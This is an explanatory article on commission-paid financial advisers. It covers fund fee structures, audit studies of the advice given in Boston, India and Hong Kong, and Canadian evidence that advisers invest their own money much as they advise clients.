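# Commission-Paid Financial Advisers Who Believe Their Own Costly Advice, and What Personal Conduct Proves

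## How advisers are paid and what their funds cost

A financial adviser recommends investments to private clients and often places the orders as well. The term covers brokers, financial planners and dealers who sell mutual funds, which pool the money of many savers and invest it. According to the 2013 Survey of Consumer Finances, nearly 40 million American households took advice from a planner or a broker. Many advisers don't bill their clients but earn their living from commissions, which are paid when a client buys an investment, usually by the company that runs the fund. Most funds that pay commissions are expensive, and over the long run most of them do worse than cheap funds that simply hold a whole market.

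Critics of the industry blame advisers' costly recommendations on a conflict of interest. Some economists have proposed instead that advisers believe in what they sell, and have tested this by examining the advisers' own investment accounts. People now also ask how much private conduct can prove about the judgment of AI company employees, whose personal choices are sometimes cited as proof that they judge the technology honestly.

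The fullest records come from Canada. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018) studied two fund dealers with more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers received no salary. They earned commissions, which they shared with their firm in return for the use of its brand and back office, and they could recommend any mutual fund on the market.

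### One sale over ten years

Suppose a client of such an adviser has 50,000 Canadian dollars to invest, a little less than the average account at the two firms. Most funds come in several versions that hold the same investments but pay the adviser differently. The adviser chooses a version in consultation with the client. Linnainmaa and colleagues give the typical rates.

With a front-end load, the client pays the adviser on the day of the purchase. They can negotiate the charge, up to a maximum that the fund company sets, typically 5%. At 5% on a purchase of 50,000, the adviser receives 2,500 and 47,500 goes into the fund. The fund company also pays the adviser a trailing commission, or trailer fee, of about 1% of the holding's value each year for as long as the client keeps it. That is 475 in the first year. If the holding's value did not change, the adviser would receive 4,750 in trailers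 over ten years, and 7,250 in total. The client may sell at any time without a further charge.

With a back-end load, the client pays nothing at purchase and all 50,000 goes into the fund. The fund company pays the adviser a sales commission of about 5%, again 2,500, and a lower trailer of about 0.5%, or 250 a year, for a total of 5,000 over ten years. The client owes a deferred sales charge only if they sell early. The charge is highest in the first year and usually falls to zero after five to seven years, and many funds let the client sell a tenth of the shares each year without paying it. A client who stays for the full ten years never pays a separate charge, and may well think that the advice cost nothing.

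A low-load fund works the same way, with a smaller commission and a charge that expires sooner. The adviser receives nothing up front on a no-load fund, though the fund company may still pay a trailer. The remaining version, the F-class, has no load or commission. Fund companies designed it for fee-only advisers, who charge their clients directly.

The adviser and the firm split this money. In a survey of the ten largest Canadian dealers in 2010, the adviser's average share was 78%, which would leave the adviser 3,900 of the 5,000 from the back-end sale.

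Apart from the front-end load, the client pays for everything through the management expense ratio (MER), the share of a fund's value that the fund company deducts each year for its costs. The company takes a portion each day, so the client sees only a slightly lower fund price. The MER averaged 2.36% for the funds that clients of the two firms bought, close to the Canadian average at the time. On an investment of 50,000, that is 1,180 a year, and if the trailer is 1%, more than two-fifths of it goes to the adviser and the dealer. People in the industry often state these percentages in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 2.36% is 236 basis points.

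### Active funds against index funds

The clients had 98.5% of their money in actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments in the hope of beating the market. An index fund instead holds a whole market, such as every share in Canada's main stock index. Because it needs no analysts and trades little, it can charge a small fraction of what an actively managed fund does. Index funds had only 1.5% of the Canadian mutual fund market in those years, compared with 9% in the United States, although more than half of Canada's hundred largest fund families offered one.

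Active funds can be expected to trail the market on average because of their higher costs. All investors together own the market, so before costs they must together earn its return. Investors in index funds earn roughly that return, so active investors as a group must earn it too, before costs. They fall behind once the higher costs of picking and trading investments are deducted. One active manager can beat the market, but only at the expense of other active investors. The finance scholar Kenneth French estimated that the average investor would have gained 67 basis points (0.67 percentage points) a year between 1980 and 2006 by switching to a fund that held the whole American market.

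One cannot tell from the argument how many individual funds beat their index. *SPIVA Canada Mid-Year 2026* (Nelesen, Hyman and Flaherty, 2026), a scorecard of fund performance, reports that 98.8% of active Canadian equity funds trailed their index over the ten years to June 2026, as did 94.3% of Canadian funds that invest in American shares and 100% of international equity funds. Over the same decade, 43.9% of the Canadian equity funds merged or closed. The publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, makes its money from indexes, and the funds are compared with an index, which has no costs, rather than with an index fund, which does.

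Morningstar's *Active fund manager success rates ticked up* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by measuring American active funds against real index funds. Just over 40% of the active funds survived and beat them over the year to June 2026. Over ten years about 75% fell behind, as InvestmentNews reported from the same data. Only 5% of active funds in large, fast-growing American companies won over ten years, compared with more than 44% in corporate bonds and global real estate. Cheap active funds also did better than expensive ones. In 16 of 20 categories, choosing from the cheapest fifth raised the odds of picking a winner. Active managers can also do well over short periods. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that an average of only 38% of American bond funds trailed their benchmarks in the first half of 2026, though 67% of large-company equity funds did.

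Fees may not be the whole explanation. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* compared mutual funds with the accounts of large institutions and found that about the same share of equity portfolios trailed over the long term before fees as after. That is compatible with the argument above, which determines the average return on all active money but not the number of winners. A minority of managers can hold the few stocks that rise sharply while most miss them.

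Economists judge a portfolio by its alpha, the return left after subtracting what its exposure to market risks would have earned. If a fund returns 7% in a year when a plain mix of shares and bonds with the same risks returns 8%, its alpha for the year is minus 1%. Linnainmaa and colleagues calculated the combined alpha of all the clients' holdings, allowing for six kinds of market risk. Before any costs it was minus 0.69% a year, which is too close to zero to rule out chance. After the MER it was minus 3.07%, and after loads minus 3.22%. Commissions explain only part of this shortfall. By the paper's calculation, the clients would have trailed by about 2.3% a year even if their advisers had worked for free.

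Two percentage points a year look small beside the ordinary swings of the stock market, but they compound. Let 50,000 grow for 25 years at 6% a year before costs. With a yearly cost of *c*, the final sum is 50,000 × (1.06 − *c*)²⁵:

| Yearly cost | What it pays for | Value after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | an index fund, no advice | about 205,000 |
| 1.2% | the same index fund and a fee-only adviser at 1% | about 161,000 |
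| 2.36% | the average fund the Canadian clients bought, trailer included | about 122,000 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is a little over 82,000, more than the client put in. Some of it pays for advice, which the 2.36% covers and the 0.2% does not, so it would be unfair to call the whole gap waste. The middle row includes an assumed 1% fee for advice. On these figures, advice accounts for roughly half of the gap and the more expensive fund for the other half. All three rows assume the same return before costs, which is roughly consistent with the clients' alpha before costs.

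### Misaligned pay and the adviser's duty

An adviser's pay is misaligned when the adviser earns more by recommending something other than what serves the client best. In the example above, the front-end sale brings in 7,250 over ten years, and an index fund that pays no commission brings in nothing. Up-front commissions also reward switching funds, because each new purchase triggers another payment, while a client who keeps the same fund generates only the trailer. The term describes only the incentive, so an adviser with badly misaligned pay may still recommend the cheap fund.

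Charging fees instead of commissions reduces the problem but does not remove it. An adviser who takes a yearly percentage of the client's assets earns less if the client uses savings to pay off a mortgage. In the standard form they must give to new clients, American firms acknowledge that fee-charging advisers, like brokers on commission, have an incentive to sell whatever brings them extra income.

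How far an adviser may follow the incentive depends on the law. In the years the Canadian data cover, advisers had to "deal fairly, honestly and in good faith" with clients and recommend investments that fitted the client's goals and risk tolerance. This suitability duty is less strict than a fiduciary duty, which requires advisers to put the client's interests ahead of their own. American law on workplace retirement plans requires prudence and loyalty. Advisers who fall short risk a lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026).

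Suppose a 60-year-old client wants moderate risk, and two funds hold nearly the same mix of shares and bonds, but one charges 2.36% and the other 0.2%. Both are suitable, so an adviser under a suitability duty may recommend the expensive fund and collect the trailing commission. A fiduciary needs a reason other than the commission to think the expensive fund is better for this client. An adviser who thinks highly of that fund's manager will feel they have such a reason.

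The United States has both standards. A broker-dealer typically earns a commission on each trade, while a registered investment adviser typically charges a percentage of assets and owes a fiduciary duty. Many investors cannot tell the two apart, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, introduced the standard form. Wan and Lighthall (2022), in *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships*, tested 618 people before and after they read it. Afterward, participants understood the difference better and were also more inclined to choose the broker.

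Pay rules have changed since 2013, when the Canadian records end, though not all in one direction. Australia had moved against commissions in 2012, and the United Kingdom banned them in 2013. Canada's provincial regulators barred fund companies from paying up-front sales commissions from June 2022, which ended new back-end and low-load sales, but they did not ban trailers on advised sales. European Union law forbids commissions for portfolio management and for advice that a firm presents as independent. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The European Commission's Retail Investment Package*, it allows them for other advice if they improve the quality of the advice and do not work against the client's interest. The Netherlands has a wider ban. In 2023 the European Commission proposed to extend the EU's ban to sales without advice. By November 2026, according to *EU Friday* (2026)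 by Joost Mulder, a lobbying consultant and sharp critic of the fund industry, the compromise before the European Parliament called for fund managers to prove value for money. Parliament rejected it, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026) records that the file is now with the Council, which represents the member states. In the United States, the Department of Labor tried in 2016 and 2024 to bring more retirement advice under fiduciary duty. Courts struck down both rules, and in March 2026 the department restored its narrower test from 1975. American brokers are still subject to the SEC's Regulation Best Interest of 2019, which sets a stricter standard than suitability but a weaker one than full fiduciary duty.

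In much of the world, then, an adviser can still earn more by recommending the more expensive fund. The fund's MER and the long record of funds like it are public. An adviser who recommends the fund may know all this and sell it for the commission, or may have looked at the same record and concluded that a good manager is worth the price.

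## Costly advice: what advisers told researchers posing as clients

Account records show what clients bought but not who suggested it. A client with an expensive fund may have asked for it against the adviser's wishes. To hear the advice itself, economists run audit studies, in which trained people pose as clients, tell advisers a prepared story and record the recommendations. Regulators and consumer groups call this mystery shopping.

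The researchers randomly assign a story to each visit. Real clients with index funds may be richer or better informed than those with cash, and may look for a different sort of adviser, so a difference in the advice they get could have many causes. Random assignment makes the advisers who hear each story alike on average, so a consistent difference in their advice must come from the story. *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of relying on real clients with an earlier study of about 27,000 meetings at a German bank. Advisers there were more likely to suggest the bank's own high-cost funds to women, but the records alone could not rule out that the women had wanted those funds.

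An audit covers only the first meeting, and no money changes hands. Some advisers may give better advice once they know a client.

### Four portfolios in Boston

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent professional mystery shoppers to advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008. They planned 480 visits and completed 284. Half the shoppers were in their thirties and half in their early fifties. They asked how to invest retirement savings held outside a workplace plan, according to Schoar's 2015 statement for a forum on middle-class economics.

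Each auditor described one of four portfolios. In the return-chasing portfolio, 30% of the money was in industries that had recently done well, and the auditor asked about putting much more there. In another, 30% was in shares of the auditor's supposed employer, and the auditor asked about buying more. The index portfolio was already well diversified and cheap. Auditors in the control group held only cash and bank deposits and asked for general advice.

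| Portfolio | What would serve the client | What would pay the adviser | Visits in which the adviser supported the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return-chasing | spreading the money more widely | going along, since chasing winners means frequent purchases | 19.4% |
| Employer's shares | selling most of them | selling them and buying funds | 9.7% |
| Index funds | leaving the portfolio alone | moving to actively managed funds | 2.4% |
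| Cash | investing in cheap, diversified funds | investing in actively managed funds | (control group) |

When a client holds shares in their employer, selling them serves both the client and the adviser. Someone whose salary and savings depend on the same company can lose both at once, and the adviser earns nothing until the shares are sold. With the return-chasing and index portfolios, the client's interest conflicts with the adviser's pay. Advisers who put the client first would discourage the return-chasing and leave the index portfolio unchanged.

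Auditors with index portfolios got the least support, and advisers urged 85.4% of them to change strategy. Across all visits, advisers recommended actively managed funds about half the time and index funds 7.5% of the time. Most advisers did not endorse return-chasing either, but their response to the index portfolio is stronger evidence of costly advice because those auditors had made no mistake for the adviser to correct.

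These percentages come from few visits. Both figures for index investors are consistent with 41 visits in which one adviser supported the client's strategy and 35 urged a change. A regression in Schoar (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, uses 204 visits and adjusts for the auditor's age, income and family. In it, advisers are 28 percentage points less likely to encourage index investors than return-chasers to go further with their strategy, and 40 points more likely to discourage them. The unadjusted gap in support is 17 points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the adjustments, but its direction is the same with or without them. The direction is also the same for clients with about $50,000 and those with about $100,000.

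Schoar also gives results for a larger sample of 456 visits in Boston and New York. Advisers recommended active funds in 50% of these visits and index funds in 10%. They suggested a change of strategy in 67% and encouraged more of the existing one in 13%. They asked the client's age in 85% of visits and the client's income in 79%. They brought up fees without prompting in 60%, though Schoar reports that in the Boston visits, advisers who mentioned fees usually played down their importance. After 70% of visits, the auditors said they would return to the adviser with their own money.

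Clients can evidently like an adviser who gives poor advice. In a later laboratory experiment, Schoar showed volunteers from Boston and Cambridge employers a video of an adviser arguing for either active investing or passive investing (holding index funds). Volunteers who knew more about finance rated the passive advice higher. Those who knew little rated all the advice about the same, and either video could change their minds.

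The bias was stronger among brokers than among advisers with a fiduciary duty. Schoar reported that fiduciaries were less likely to move clients out of index funds or encourage their mistakes. Neither account gives figures for the difference. The researchers could not randomly assign advisers to be brokers or fiduciaries, so the two groups may differ in training and outlook as well as in pay and legal duty.

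### Life insurance in India

Supporters of active funds can dispute the verdict on the Boston advisers, since some active funds do beat the market. The product studied in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) is harder to defend. The researchers sent auditors to life insurance agents in Chennai and Ahmedabad who each worked for a single insurer and lived on commission.

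Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life insurance, and the very similar endowment policy, combine that cover with savings and eventually pay out even if the customer survives. The paper prices both for a 35-year-old man who wants 500,000 rupees of cover, about $10,000 at the time. A popular endowment policy from the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation costs him 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, while a 25-year term policy costs 2,767 a year. If he buys the term policy and puts the difference into government savings certificates at 8%, his family gets more than the endowment would pay, whichever year he dies. If he lives, his savings after 25 years are worth 50% more than the endowment. Economists call the endowment a dominated product because another choice at the same price is better whatever happens.

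The ranking is reversed for the agent, because the endowment pays a higher commission. One bank that sold another insurer's policies capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for policies with savings and 25% for term policies. At those rates, the endowment in the example would pay a first-year commission of about 8,800 rupees, and the term policy about 700.

In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent recommended a whole life or endowment policy. Anagol and colleagues then had the auditors say they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank. Even so, only 9% of agents recommended term insurance.

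In the main experiment, the researchers randomly varied the needs and beliefs that auditors expressed. Some auditors asked for affordable protection for their family, which called for term insurance. Others said they lacked the discipline to save on their own, which gave the agent a fair reason to suggest whole life. Separately, each auditor claimed to have heard that one of the two was a good product. Among auditors who needed term insurance, 5% got a recommendation for term alone and 74% for whole life alone. A stated need for cheap protection raised the chance that the agent would include a term policy by 12 percentage points, and a stated belief in term insurance raised it by 10. Agents thus responded nearly as much to customers' opinions as to their needs. They also left mistaken opinions uncorrected when the more suitable policy would have paid them more, perhaps because contradicting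 a customer can lose the sale.

The agents mostly gave way by adding a term policy to the whole life policy, which raised the recommended cover without changing the recommended premium much. According to the auditors, agents usually estimated how much the customer could afford each month before considering the cover.

The researchers also tested some common remedies:

- **Competition.** Half the auditors said that their information came from another agent, and the other half named a friend. When a customer needed term insurance but believed in whole life, mentioning the rival made agents about 10 percentage points more likely to include a term policy. They were no more likely to recommend term alone.
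- **Knowledge.** Auditors who said they were familiar with the types of policy were 10 points more likely to hear term insurance included, a result on the edge of statistical significance.
- **Disclosure.** From July 2010 agents had to disclose their commission on one type of policy, which invested the savings in shares. Before the rule, 80 to 90% of agents recommended this policy to auditors who asked about it, and afterward 40 to 65% did. They switched to whole life policies, whose commissions were high and still undisclosed, and recommended term insurance no more often. The mix of agents also changed at that point, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

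Anagol and colleagues offer a model of why rival insurers don't win customers by explaining all this to them. In the model, informed customers shop on price, which drives the price of term insurance down to its cost and leaves nothing for commissions. Uninformed customers buy from whichever agent persuades them, so insurers compete for them by paying agents more and recover the money by charging more for whole life. Fiercer competition for these customers therefore makes whole life more expensive. An insurer that taught uninformed customers to buy term insurance would have no margin left to pay the agents who did the teaching.

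### Brokers and planners in Hong Kong

Bhattacharya and colleagues sent auditors to all 65 local firms in Hong Kong that would give them an appointment for investment advice. The auditors made 463 usable visits between 2018 and 2019. At any one time, sixteen men and sixteen women posed as people saving for retirement. Their scripts varied whether the client seemed confident or unsure, willing or unwilling to take risks, and settled in Hong Kong or likely to move abroad.

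The researchers judged advice by whether it exposed clients to risk that brings no reward. They could not judge it by its fees, because Hong Kong had only three funds that tracked its broad market. Someone who owns shares in only two or three companies can lose heavily if one fails, and could avoid that danger without giving up expected return by owning shares in many. The researchers counted advice as poor if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, or only local ones. Advice was poor in 38% of visits by the first test and 39% by the second.

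These figures are conservative because the researchers counted as acceptable the 30% of visits in which the adviser recommended no specific product. Of the visits that did produce a recommendation, about 55% failed the first test.

Hong Kong also has two kinds of firm that earn commissions differently. Securities firms trade on the local exchange and keep the whole commission, while financial planning firms have to send orders through a broker and share it. Advisers at securities firms recommended only individual risky securities in 41% of visits, compared with 25% at planning firms. Both kinds of firm have to share the commission on foreign shares, so they have a similar reason to favor local ones. Advisers recommended only local securities in 40% of visits to securities firms and 35% of visits to planning firms, a gap small enough to be chance. If securities firms simply hired less competent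 people, one would expect their advisers to do worse on both measures.

Pay does not explain why the planners treated women differently from men. They gave undiversified advice to 37% of women and 14% of men. Securities firms gave such advice at similar rates, to 43% of women and 39% of men. The planners' figures come from only 75 visits, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance.

Bhattacharya and colleagues account for both results with a model of what the adviser stands to gain. Let *g* stand for how poor the advice is, with zero for the best advice. The adviser's payoff is

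(*f* + *m*(*g*)) × *θ* − *C*(*g*)

where *f* is the fee, *m*(*g*) the commission, *θ* the probability that the client stays, and *C*(*g*) the cost of giving poor advice, such as a penalty or a bad conscience. The adviser lets the advice get worse until a little more commission, multiplied by the chance of keeping the client, no longer covers the added cost. Securities firms go further because their commission rises faster. Planners go further with women because they expect women to know less about finance and so to stay despite poor advice. Securities firms attract clients who know a moderate amount, men and women alike, and have less reason to distinguish. The researchers did not measure what advisers thought of their clients, so this last step is an inference from the pattern of advice.

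### What counts as good advice

Advice is good if the client had no clearly better option, given the client's needs and what the adviser could know at the time. Later returns are a poor test of advice because market movements can make a sound portfolio lose money or a reckless one double. Schoar likewise argues that the law should judge whether the advice was sound and not punish advisers because the market fell.

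People who accept this definition still disagree about which options are clearly better. The Indian study requires the fewest assumptions, because term insurance and a savings account beat the endowment for anyone able to save. The Hong Kong study requires only the principle of diversification. The Boston study depends on evidence that index funds outperform active funds, which is strong on average but allows for exceptions. An adviser could claim that a recommended active fund is an exception, but would need a way to identify such funds in advance.

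Official exercises often judge advice by a different standard, which affects the results. British regulators reported on 231 visits to six retail banks at about the time the country's ban on commissions took effect. About three-quarters of the customers received good advice and 11% received unsuitable advice, according to Sinclair, in *FSA uncovers poor bank investment advice after mystery shop*. When the consumer group Which? sent researchers posing as retired savers to bank and building society advisers, it rated only five of 37 as good. Advisers' failings included not properly assessing the customer's attitude to risk and not explaining the compensation scheme for savers, according to Professional Adviser's *High street banks panned after retirement advice sting*. A European Commission study of 1,200 visits in 2011 rated nearly 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues object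 that the study marked advisers down for recommending any shares or mutual funds because it considered them too risky. Under that standard, an adviser who recommended a low-cost index fund would have failed.

Regulators' recent mystery shopping has mostly checked whether advisers followed the required steps. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin (2025), sent mystery shoppers to six insurers that sold policies with an investment component. Not all of them asked what the customer wanted or needed, and only about half documented whether the product they recommended was suitable. BaFin's *Investment certificates* (2025) covers two kinds of structured product that banks sell to savers. BaFin found no serious or systematic failings, but banks did not consistently disclose their margins. For that investigation, BaFin combined mystery shopping with consumer surveys, according to Finance Magnates'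 *BaFin Survey Finds Half of Clients Don’t Understand Structured Investment Products*.

An adviser can pass such a check and still recommend the more expensive of two suitable funds. Poor marks do not prove a conflict of interest either. In July 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published *Basic Bank Accounts*, based on 298 mystery shops by people who needed a simple account and wanted no investments. The regulator rated 34% of the conversations poor or very poor.

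### Money doctors

*Money Doctors* (2015), by Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, defends advisers on another ground, that their advice can be good even though their funds trail the market. Many people find investing frightening and would leave their savings in the bank if they had to decide alone. Clients trust an adviser as patients trust a doctor, without being able to check the advice, and this trust makes them less anxious about a given risk, so they take more of it. Shares have tended to earn more than deposits, so these clients may end up with more money even after high fees. Trust also lets advisers charge more than a stranger could, because clients would not feel as comfortable with someone cheaper.

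The 50,000 from the earlier example would grow to about 64,000 over 25 years in a bank account at 1%, and to about 122,000 in the average fund the Canadian clients bought. Someone who would otherwise have left the money in the bank would end up with nearly twice as much by following the expensive adviser. An audit that compares the recommendation only with the ideal portfolio misses this gain. Anagol and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their insurance experiments, which did not measure the benefit agents may provide by getting people to buy cover that they need and would otherwise put off.

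Yet the same client would have had about 161,000 with an index fund and a fee-only adviser charging 1% a year. Reassurance explains why someone might pay for an adviser, but not why the adviser has to put the money in an expensive fund. Defenders can answer that many clients won't pay a visible fee and will only pay for help through a commission inside the fund. That may be true of some people who hold cash.

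This explanation does not fit the Boston auditors who already owned index funds. They were in the market with a diversified, cheap portfolio, so an adviser who wanted to calm their nerves could have told them to keep it. It also explains little about the advice given to the Indian auditors who wanted protection for their families and had said they would save elsewhere.

The theory also predicts some of what the audits found. Clients invest more, and pay more in fees, when an adviser shares their enthusiasm for investments that have been rising, so the adviser gains by encouraging it. Gennaioli and his co-authors call this pandering. A client may be better off with such an adviser than with none, but still get worse advice than the adviser could have given.

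### What the advisers may have been thinking

In all three places, advisers tended to recommend what paid them. But the researchers randomized the client's story, not the adviser's pay or beliefs. In Boston, an adviser who only wanted the commission would have given the same advice as one who believed in active funds.

The Boston visits produced one hint that some advisers knew better. Advisers at first reacted more warmly to the index portfolio than to the others, although they went on to advise against it. Mullainathan and colleagues read this as a possible sign that some of them recognized a sound portfolio. Politeness would not explain the difference, since it should have benefited every portfolio equally. But an adviser who believed in active management could react the same way. Such an adviser might see an index investor as sensible and careful, more so than someone with 30% in last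 year's winners, and still think that a skilled manager would do better.

The planners in Hong Kong raise a similar suspicion, because if they gave women worse advice expecting them not to notice, they must have known it was worse. But experience could produce the same pattern without that knowledge. An adviser who has found that some clients welcome share tips while others argue may keep offering them to clients who seem receptive. In the model, guilt discourages bad advice, so a sincere adviser, who would feel none, might give worse advice than a cynic who felt some.

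The Indian agents who dropped a policy once they had to disclose its commission clearly expected customers to dislike the commission, but they may still have thought the policy was good. Many agents dismissed term insurance because the customer would probably live and the premiums would be "wasted", which is both a common misunderstanding of insurance and a useful sales argument. One asked an auditor who wanted term cover, "Are you planning on killing yourself?" Another described a whole life policy as term insurance. The official study guide for new agents said that nothing else could replicate whole life. Anagol and colleagues thought agents were unlikely to have systematically learned otherwise in training, and left open whether they did so on the job. The auditors had learned the difference between the two products in their own training, and when the researchers offered the last three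 auditors a bonus toward a life insurance policy of their choice, all three bought term.

Advisers give divided answers when asked directly about their advice. Two Canadian regulators surveyed nearly 2,900 people who sold mutual funds for banks in Ontario. Investment Executive's *Proprietary shelves, sales pressure not a problem, most retail planners say* reports that a quarter said clients at least sometimes got recommendations that were not in their interest. Wealth Professional's *One in four bank reps say clients get the wrong product sometimes* reports that 40% said their employers' sales scorecards influenced what they recommended. These sellers evidently knew that pay and targets could distort advice, though the question about clients' interests concerned clients in general, not the respondent's own. In Investment Executive's separate interviews with bank advisers, most denied any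 pressure to sell, and one at a branch in Ontario said, "We do what's right for the client."

An adviser who privately preferred index funds would have good reason to hide it from a client, a regulator or a journalist, but much less reason to avoid those funds in their own retirement account, which the auditors never saw.

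## Sincerity: what advisers buy with their own money

People are sincere when they say what they believe. An adviser who recommends an expensive fund is sincere if they think it is the best choice for the client, even if the fund is a poor one, but not if they recommend it only for the commission. A client or an auditor would hear the same advice in either case.

The two ought to invest their own savings differently, because an adviser who buys a poor fund for himself bears a loss too. Brian Melzer, one of the economists who studied the two Canadian dealers, recommends this test in the Tuck School of Business's *Does Financial Advice Cost More Than It Should?*. To find out whether advisers do what they think is right, he says, "look at how they behave on their own behalf." Economists have applied the same test to other groups, including real estate agents who sell their own homes.

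A weakness of the test is that an adviser who expects clients to ask "What do you own yourself?" might buy a bad fund just to have a good answer. An adviser's own purchases are good evidence of belief only if they are kept private or the adviser no longer has anyone to impress.

### Advisers' accounts and clients' accounts

Of the 4,407 advisers at the two dealers, 3,276 kept savings at their own firm. Clients could not see these accounts unless the adviser showed them. Linnainmaa and colleagues could find them because an identifier on the accounts also marked their owners as advisers, and compared them with the accounts of 488,263 clients. The average adviser had 112,100 Canadian dollars in the account, about twice as much as the average client. Most advisers rated their financial knowledge as high, though a handful chose "low", which the form defined as neither following the markets nor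 understanding the basic features of investments.

Linnainmaa and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021. A few figures changed slightly from the draft of May 2018, which has the following averages:

| | Advisers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| MER of the funds they bought | 2.43% | 2.36% |
| Share of money in index and other passive funds | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Yearly turnover, retirement accounts | 39% | 31% |
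| Yearly turnover, general accounts | 52% | 34% |
| Rank of the funds they bought, by return over the previous year (100 is best) | 63 | 60 |
| Yearly swings that a world share index does not explain | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Alpha after the MER | −3.66% | −3.07% |
| Alpha after loads and the advisers' own commissions | −3.01% | −3.22% |

Turnover is the value of funds bought and sold in a year as a share of the portfolio. The rank by past return measures return chasing, and someone who ignored past returns would score about 50.

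With their own money, advisers did what economists warn against slightly more than their clients did. They bought more expensive funds, traded more, chased returns more and diversified less. Before costs, their alpha was 0.55 percentage points a year below their clients', a gap too large to attribute to chance. Advisers also earn commissions on what they buy for themselves, and these made up the difference. After the dealer's share of the commissions, advisers finished 0.21 points ahead of their clients, which could easily be chance.

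The passive share limits how many advisers could have been secret index investors. If advisers held an average of 1.2% of their money in passive funds, at most 1.2% of them could have held only passive funds in these accounts, and at most 2.4% could have held half or more of their money in passive funds.

Still, similar averages don't show that advisers bought what they recommended. Hardly anyone in Canada owned index funds in those years, and both groups' funds were near the middle of the Canadian range for cost, so two unrelated groups of Canadian savers might also have had similar averages. A better test is whether each adviser's account resembles those of their own clients more than those of other advisers' clients.

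Clients' investing loosely resembles their advisers' own. According to a summary of the published article by Linnainmaa and colleagues, the correlations between advisers' and clients' behavior range from 0.12 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match. In the 2018 draft, when an adviser's own purchases ranked ten points higher for past returns, the clients' purchases ranked about 2.4 points higher. In the published article, clients whose advisers' own portfolios were in the worst-performing tenth earned 1.7 percentage points a year less than clients whose advisers were in the best tenth. Clients whose advisers had the most expensive portfolios held funds that cost 0.26 percentage points more than those held by clients whose advisers had the cheapest.

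The match is more striking for individual funds. Four-fifths of advisers' purchases were of funds that their clients already held or bought in the same month. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45% chance that at least one client also bought it for the first time that month. When the researchers paired advisers with other advisers' clients at random, the chance never rose above 4%. The figures were similar for advisers with ten clients or fewer, who are less likely to match a client by luck than advisers with hundreds.

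*Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study with data from three dealers, compared advisers' pay with their own investing habits as explanations for what clients did. Some advisers earned much more than others per dollar of client money, and these differences explained 0.4% of the variation in clients' return chasing. Adding the adviser's own return chasing raised the figure to 11.2%. This is weaker evidence against the conflict-of-interest explanation than it looks, because all these advisers earned commissions. The comparison shows that the better-paid advisers did not behave very differently from the rest, but it cannot show how any of them would have behaved without commissions.

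### Clients who lost their adviser

These correlations could come from how clients choose advisers. People who like funds that did well last year may look for an adviser who likes them too, and then client and adviser would own similar funds even if the adviser never recommended anything. In that case we could learn nothing about the advice from the adviser's account.

To separate the adviser's influence from this matching of clients with similar advisers, Linnainmaa and colleagues studied clients whose adviser had died, retired or left the industry. They excluded clients who chose to switch, because their tastes might have changed. Clients who lost their adviser had little say in the replacement, because dealers usually transferred the whole client list. About 85% of these clients stayed with the dealer, and 87% of those who stayed moved together to the same new adviser.

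Suppose an adviser's clients buy funds at around the 60th percentile for cost. The adviser retires and the clients pass to a colleague whose other clients buy at around the 40th. If the clients' own taste led them to expensive funds, they will go on buying near the 60th percentile. If the retired adviser's taste did, they will move toward the 40th. The researchers fitted an equation of this kind to everyone who had been through such a change:

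cost rank of the client's funds = *c* + *a* + chance

Here *c* is a constant for each client, the same whoever the adviser is, and *a* is a constant for each adviser, the same for all that adviser's clients. The client constants alone explained 30.7% of the variation in cost, and adding the adviser constants raised this to 47.9%. So clients had tastes of their own, but advisers also had a large effect.

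The timing of purchases supports the same conclusion. Before clients changed advisers, more than 5% of their purchases fell within a month of their current adviser's purchase of the same fund, and only 1% matched a purchase by their future adviser. Afterward, the overlap with the new adviser rose more than fourfold, almost to the level of the overlap with the old one, an increase that clients' long-standing tastes could not produce.

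*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), a companion study of more than 10,000 advisers at four firms, applied the same method to risk. (The published version covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect's *Retail Financial Advice* (2017).) Clients' age, income, stated risk tolerance and other characteristics explained 13% of the variation in how much they held in shares. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%. For the proportion of that money invested in Canadian companies, the figure rose from 4% to nearly 28%. The adviser's own holdings were the best predictor of both measures.

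An adviser who gives a cautious client the same mix of shares and bonds that the adviser owns may be sincere and still give unsuitable advice. Foerster and colleagues found that older clients in particular held far more in shares than they would have in a standard retirement fund.

They also tested the idea in *Money Doctors* that advisers help by getting nervous people to invest at all. In 2001 a new registration rule reduced the supply of advisers everywhere in Canada except Quebec. By comparing households in Quebec with those elsewhere, the researchers estimated that having an adviser raised the share of a household's money in risky assets by 30 percentage points. If such assets earn 6% a year more than safe ones, that adds 1.8% a year to the household's return. Clients paid about 1.7% more in fees than a retirement fund with a preset mix would have charged, which used up nearly all the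 gain. An adviser who thinks clients would otherwise have left their money in the bank therefore has some reason to believe the advice has done no harm.

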